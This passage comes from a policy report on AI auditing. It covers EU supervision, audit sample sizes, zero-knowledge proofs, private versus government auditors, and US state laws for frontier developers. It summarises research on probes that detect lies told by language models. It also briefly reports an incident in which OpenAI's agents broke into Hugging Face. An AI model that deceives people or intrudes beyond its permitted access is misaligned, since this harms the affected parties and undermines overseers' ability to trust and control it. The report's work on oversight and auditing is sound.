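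The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but doesn't specify staff numbers or a budget, and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget process. The AI Office can recover the full cost of investigating a high-risk tool or other AI system under its supervision, but only when it finds a violation. The yearly fee that platforms pay under the DSA is a steadier source of money for permanent staff.

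### Self-assessment or routine outside audits

Critics argue that the Act relies too much on companies to find their own faults. Hartmann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who thinks it isn't enough for a provider to assess its own system before release and monitor it afterwards. They also object that the Act gives researchers, journalists and campaign groups no right to access a provider's data, so outsiders can't easily make up for weak public supervision. They want such access and outside audits, at least for high-risk systems.

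The main arguments against routine audits concern cost and capacity. The European Parliament and Council justified the Omnibus by pointing out that delays in producing standards and setting up authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They were arguing for delay, but the same reasoning applies to compulsory audits, because auditors have no clear criterion without a detailed standard and there may be too few qualified assessors. Auditing every system would also mean spending as much on harmless tools as on dangerous ones, whereas authorities can concentrate on the systems most likely to cause harm.

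Experience elsewhere offers only limited support for the critics' remedy. New York's compulsory audits were often poor, and DSA auditors mainly check procedures when they examine systemic risk. If the Commission extended notified-body assessments to hiring tools, the assessments would mostly take place before sale and would not show how employers use the tools' scores.

But risk-based supervision works only if authorities can find the risky systems. Suppose a vendor saves €200,000 a year by neglecting bias tests and would pay a €2 million fine if an authority found out. The fine makes neglect unprofitable only if the chance of discovery exceeds 10% a year. If the authority randomly inspects 12 of the 600 high-risk tools on its market each year, each tool has a 2% chance of inspection.

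Good information would improve those odds by pointing inspectors to the worst tools. Doctors and injured patients can report a faulty medical device, but rejected job applicants rarely know that software played a part, and the incident reports come from the provider itself. The critics are therefore right about hiring tools in particular. An authority could still inspect some of these tools at random and compare their scores with employers' records, which the Act empowers it to request, but it would need statisticians.

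## Proposals for auditing many more systems

Regulators in New York and Brussels have far too few staff to check all the AI systems they oversee. Most proposals for closing that gap concern whether accredited private firms, government staff, or a mixture of the two should do the audits. Whoever does the audits will need enough access, data and computing power to support a conclusion, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how much of each that takes.

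### What an audit consumes

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues simulated audits to measure how the results depend on three resources: access to a model's internal calculations, the number of queries or examples, and computing power. They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns from examples how to reach the audit's conclusion. They varied each resource, retrained the probe each time, and tested it on new cases. If a probe with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and more access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

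The probe had to estimate how far apart a small classifier's average predictions were for two groups, detect when a developer had substituted the response to a different input, and detect lies told by four large language models. For the two detection tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | More access | More queries or examples | Larger probe |
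|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between groups | Cuts the error by 1–3 points | Cuts it by 4–10 points if the probe is fairly large | Cuts it by 2–10 points |
| Detect substituted responses | Raises the average score from 50% to about 69% | Help up to about 100 queries | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies | One internal layer adds 13 points, and each further layer 1 point or less | Add 17 points without internal access, 6 with it | Adds at most 3.5 points |

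When the probe had access only to a classifier's yes-or-no answers, it detected substitutions no better than chance, however many queries it used. Lie detectors worked slightly better with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer (92%) than with 3,000 conversations without that access (90%). But even with the most data and access, their average score fell from 99% on the type of lie used in training to 67% on other types, so a clean result from such a detector is weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't deceive people in other ways.

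The researchers conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could then let the auditor send more queries. But more queries help only if the responses are genuine, so the auditor should send at least some of them to the public product as an ordinary customer.

The figures won't apply directly to real audits because the classifiers had only five inputs, the researchers knew the right answers in advance, and a better method might need fewer resources.

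Real investigations can also use a lot of computing power. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a page from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $22,000 per researcher per day.

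An auditor can therefore depend on a company without taking a fee from it. Public computing power would only partly solve this. California plans CalCompute, a shared public computing service for researchers and smaller firms (PYMNTS's *AI Regulation Gains Momentum With California's New Law*). An auditor could run its own software there, but would still need the company's permission to test a model that runs only on the company's computers.

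### How many cases an auditor needs

For a simple rate, an auditor needs surprisingly few cases. The usual formula for 95% confidence is:

sample size = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

The formula gives the largest sample when the rate is 50%. At that rate, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, it gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385 cases, the figure Guidehouse used when it reviewed Meta's advertisements. The required sample is nearly the same whether a tool has scored 10,000 people or 10 million.

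Comparing groups takes many more people than estimating a single rate. With 385 men and 385 women, each group's rate has its own error, so the auditor knows the difference between them only to within about 7 points. Suppose a hiring tool selects 20% of white applicants and 16% of Native American applicants, an impact ratio of 0.8. The auditor needs about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

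If Native Americans make up 1% of applicants and the auditor uses everyone's records, about 670 Native American applicants are enough, because the other group is so large. But the employer would need about 67,000 applicants in total to have that many. A random sample of 385 applicants would include about four Native Americans.

An employer with 5,000 applicants a year can't answer this question from one year of its own records, however good its auditor is. It could combine several years of records or pool them with other employers', but the auditor would have to compare applicants for similar jobs, because pooling different jobs can hide discrimination or make it appear where there is none. A law that requires every small employer to commission a separate audit may therefore produce many reports that reveal little about small groups.

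### What cryptographic proofs could replace

Companies often refuse access to protect trade secrets or personal data. A zero-knowledge proof could remove some of these objections, because it lets a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information behind it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, give the example of a bank that has to show its credit scores come from an approved model:

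1. The bank creates a digital fingerprint of the model, which would change if anyone altered the model.
2. The bank runs the model on data that the regulator has approved.
3. Its software produces a proof that the model with this fingerprint generated these scores.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model.

For a small credit-risk model, the software took 0.7 seconds to produce a proof and 0.15 seconds to check it. An image model with 3.5 million parameters took almost eight seconds. That is fast enough for an occasional audit, but several orders of magnitude slower than running the model. The largest language model that Goyal and colleagues tested has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the image model. The proof covers a rounded version of the model, with errors of up to 0.1%, which could matter to an applicant whose score is almost exactly at the cut-off.

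Proofs could replace some checks that auditors now do by hand. Meta, for example, might have been able to prove to anyone that it had calculated its coverage figures correctly, without Guidehouse repeating the arithmetic. Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe an earlier system that verifies measures of fairness between groups without revealing the model or its data.

But the proof applies only to the fingerprinted copy of the model, and the company could run a different one for its customers. The researchers compare this risk to Volkswagen's software, which made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests. They suggest addressing it with secure hardware that reports which model is running, or with tamper-evident logs of everything the service does.

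A correct calculation can't make up for bad data. A proof would have revealed that Meta's samples were too small only if someone had included sample size in the statement to be proved. A proof also can't show whether recruiters follow a score or whether a safeguard is adequate. The researchers therefore treat proofs as evidence for an auditor to weigh. Proofs would make some audits easier to negotiate, but wouldn't greatly reduce the need for auditors.

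### Private auditors under public supervision

In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed accrediting American outside auditors, protecting their access, and creating a body to oversee them. Accreditation would make it harder for a company to refuse access by saying it knows nothing about the auditor, and the oversight body could withdraw accreditation from anyone who leaked data or did poor work. But accreditation could also exclude useful amateurs. The volunteers who compared Instacart's prices needed no special access, and a licensing rule that stopped them would have protected nobody. It makes more sense to require accreditation for access to confidential information than for auditing in general.

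Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious system for developers of the most capable models. Private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would examine each company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make decisions about safety. They would assess the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction.

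The paper gives three main reasons for using private auditors. Much of the relevant information is confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so publishing more of it wouldn't be enough. Companies can't credibly assess themselves. And governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the auditing.

The paper also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

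| Level | Evidence behind the conclusion | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information, mostly about particular systems | Best existing practice; proposed baseline for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less trust in the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
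| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An insurer that reads an AAL-1 report would know that the developer might have misled the auditor. This makes an audit's limits clearer than the Digital Services Act's (DSA's) single standard of "reasonable assurance", which auditors of large platforms have applied to very different tests. But the higher levels are not yet possible, so no audit can rule out serious deception by a developer, and ruling it out is one of the main reasons to want an independent audit. The paper calls for research and trials to make the higher levels possible.

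Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, and review the system again after a major release or serious incident.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the market, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them for the AI they buy.

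Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, which already do related work. They know more than most people about testing, but their organisations could gain from a private market.

### The case for government auditors

Governments already inspect other dangerous or complex businesses themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks.

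Government auditors don't need to win the next contract from the company they are examining. The law can also give them powers that a contract might not. OpenAI agreed to the questions for METR's investigation, whereas the European Commission can set its own under the AI Act. If Commission staff find a violation, they can pass the evidence directly to colleagues who can order a remedy. The government doesn't need a second organisation to supervise private auditors.

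Public staff can compare companies, too. Suppose four developers each test whether their models help people make weapons, and one uses a much easier test than the others. A private auditor with one client wouldn't see the difference, and confidentiality agreements might stop an auditor who works for all four from mentioning it. A government team could require the developer with the easier test to match the others' standard without revealing the others' methods.

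The argument about capacity is also weaker for frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If 15 companies each needed a permanent team of ten, the government would need 150 people. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $45 million a year, which the United States or the EU could easily afford. A levy on developers could cover the cost, as the DSA's supervisory fee does for the supervision of platforms.

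Hiring those people would still be hard, as public technical teams have found. A new government could also cut their jobs or steer them away from auditing favoured companies. A government that uses a model in its own armed forces may not want to find fault with it. Staff can also discover problems without getting them fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

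Government teams look like the better choice for auditing a handful of frontier developers, and supervised private firms for auditing thousands of smaller systems. Suppose a country wants yearly audits of 10,000 tools that screen applicants, tenants or benefit claims, and each audit takes two people a month. A regulator doing all the audits itself would need about 1,800 full-time auditors, which few regulators could hire. If private firms did the audits and the regulator repeated a random 5% of them, it would need about 90.

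### What financial auditing suggests

Supporters of private AI audits often point to accountancy. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that accounting firms risk their reputations, and that a single fraud can destroy a firm. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light.

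The example also shows how little an auditor's concern for its reputation does to prevent a bad audit. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Concern for reputation would probably influence AI auditors even less. A company with false accounts may eventually run out of money, which exposes the auditor's mistake, but a biased hiring tool can reject people for years without anything exposing it.

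Rotating auditors is the easiest remedy to adopt, and it limits how friendly an auditor and client can become. American law makes the partner in charge of a listed company's audit step down after five years, but the company can keep the same firm. EU rules generally require a new firm after ten years, with some extensions. The company still chooses the replacement, though, and a rotation rule can remove a strict auditor as easily as a lenient one. X replaced its most critical Digital Services Act auditor after one year, without any rule requiring it.

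If a regulator assigns the auditor, the company can't choose a lenient one. England does something similar for local government, where a national body, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chooses auditors for most councils and sets the fees. In 2023 auditors finished only five of 467 audits by the September deadline, partly because there were too few qualified auditors. Assigning auditors can remove a conflict of interest but doesn't increase the number of qualified auditors, and a regulator that sets fees too low may drive firms away.

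Pooled fees probably need to be combined with assigning auditors to companies, as they were in the trial of environmental auditors. If companies pay into a common fund but choose their own auditors, the auditors still have a reason to please them. Financial regulation offers little further evidence, because listed companies usually choose and pay their own auditors.

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work and penalise firms that do it badly. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. It deliberately selects many riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure still suggests that, after two decades, inspections find a lot of poor work but haven't prevented it.

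Rechecking even a small share of audits can make carelessness risky for the firms that do them. Suppose a firm does 100 AI audits a year, ten of them badly, and an inspector rechecks a random 5%. The chance of catching at least one bad audit is about 40% in a year and nearly 80% over three. The firm would have to keep its data, code and notes, and ideally a copy of the system as it was at the time, so that it couldn't blame a later update if the inspector's results differed from its own.

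Of these remedies, assigning auditors to companies and paying them from pooled fees does the most to change whom they have to please. Inspection is the best way to check whether an auditor did the work properly. Rotation adds the least as long as the company still picks the next auditor.

### What American states require of frontier developers

The first state laws on frontier AI relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations (California Legislature's *SB 53*). PYMNTS notes that California had earlier shelved a broader proposal that called for independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires safety disclosures but not a yearly audit like the one Illinois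 has since introduced, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing technical tests into law, but disclosure works only if it covers the important events. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, because the law's definition of a critical incident is mostly limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

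Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, the act requires a yearly independent audit of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls.

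The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit provisions don't cover computing power or a right to query the model, so an auditor might have to negotiate for the resources that METR needed.

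The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and the developer can withhold trade secrets from them, which makes it harder for the state to judge the auditor's work.

The audits check companies against their own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Platforms similarly supply their own benchmarks under the DSA. A developer with a modest safety plan could therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding plan. The audit can still reveal a broken promise, which disclosure alone might not. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

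California has taken the opposite approach by regulating auditors without making developers hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". These organizations can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the agency must have procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, poor work or weak security.

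The second law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing "covered" audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Volunteers who compare prices on a shopping app would probably not need to register.

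Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). This would have strongly encouraged developers to get certified, but also encouraged them to look for a lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

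In August 2026, legislators also dropped a planned state commission and state-set safety standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed those changes but still considered a separate Californian system premature. Its concern about duplication is reasonable, since a developer may not want a different approved auditor for every state. But national standards may take years, and the law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws.

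The Illinois and California approaches could complement each other, though not at first. Illinois developers must begin hiring auditors in January 2028, the same month California's criteria are due, so they may have to choose an auditor before California has designated anyone. Virginia is still considering a licensing system, and the Transparency Coalition expects its legislature to take up a bill in early 2027.

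### Federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would create federal audit requirements for frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would not need a licence. This would let new evaluators start work quickly, but the government would have one fewer way to remove bad ones because it would have no licence to revoke. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so an evaluator's findings of less serious risks would not be enough.

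Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If Congress adopts the bill before the first audits in 2028, the new wording could determine whether Illinois's audit duty still applies.
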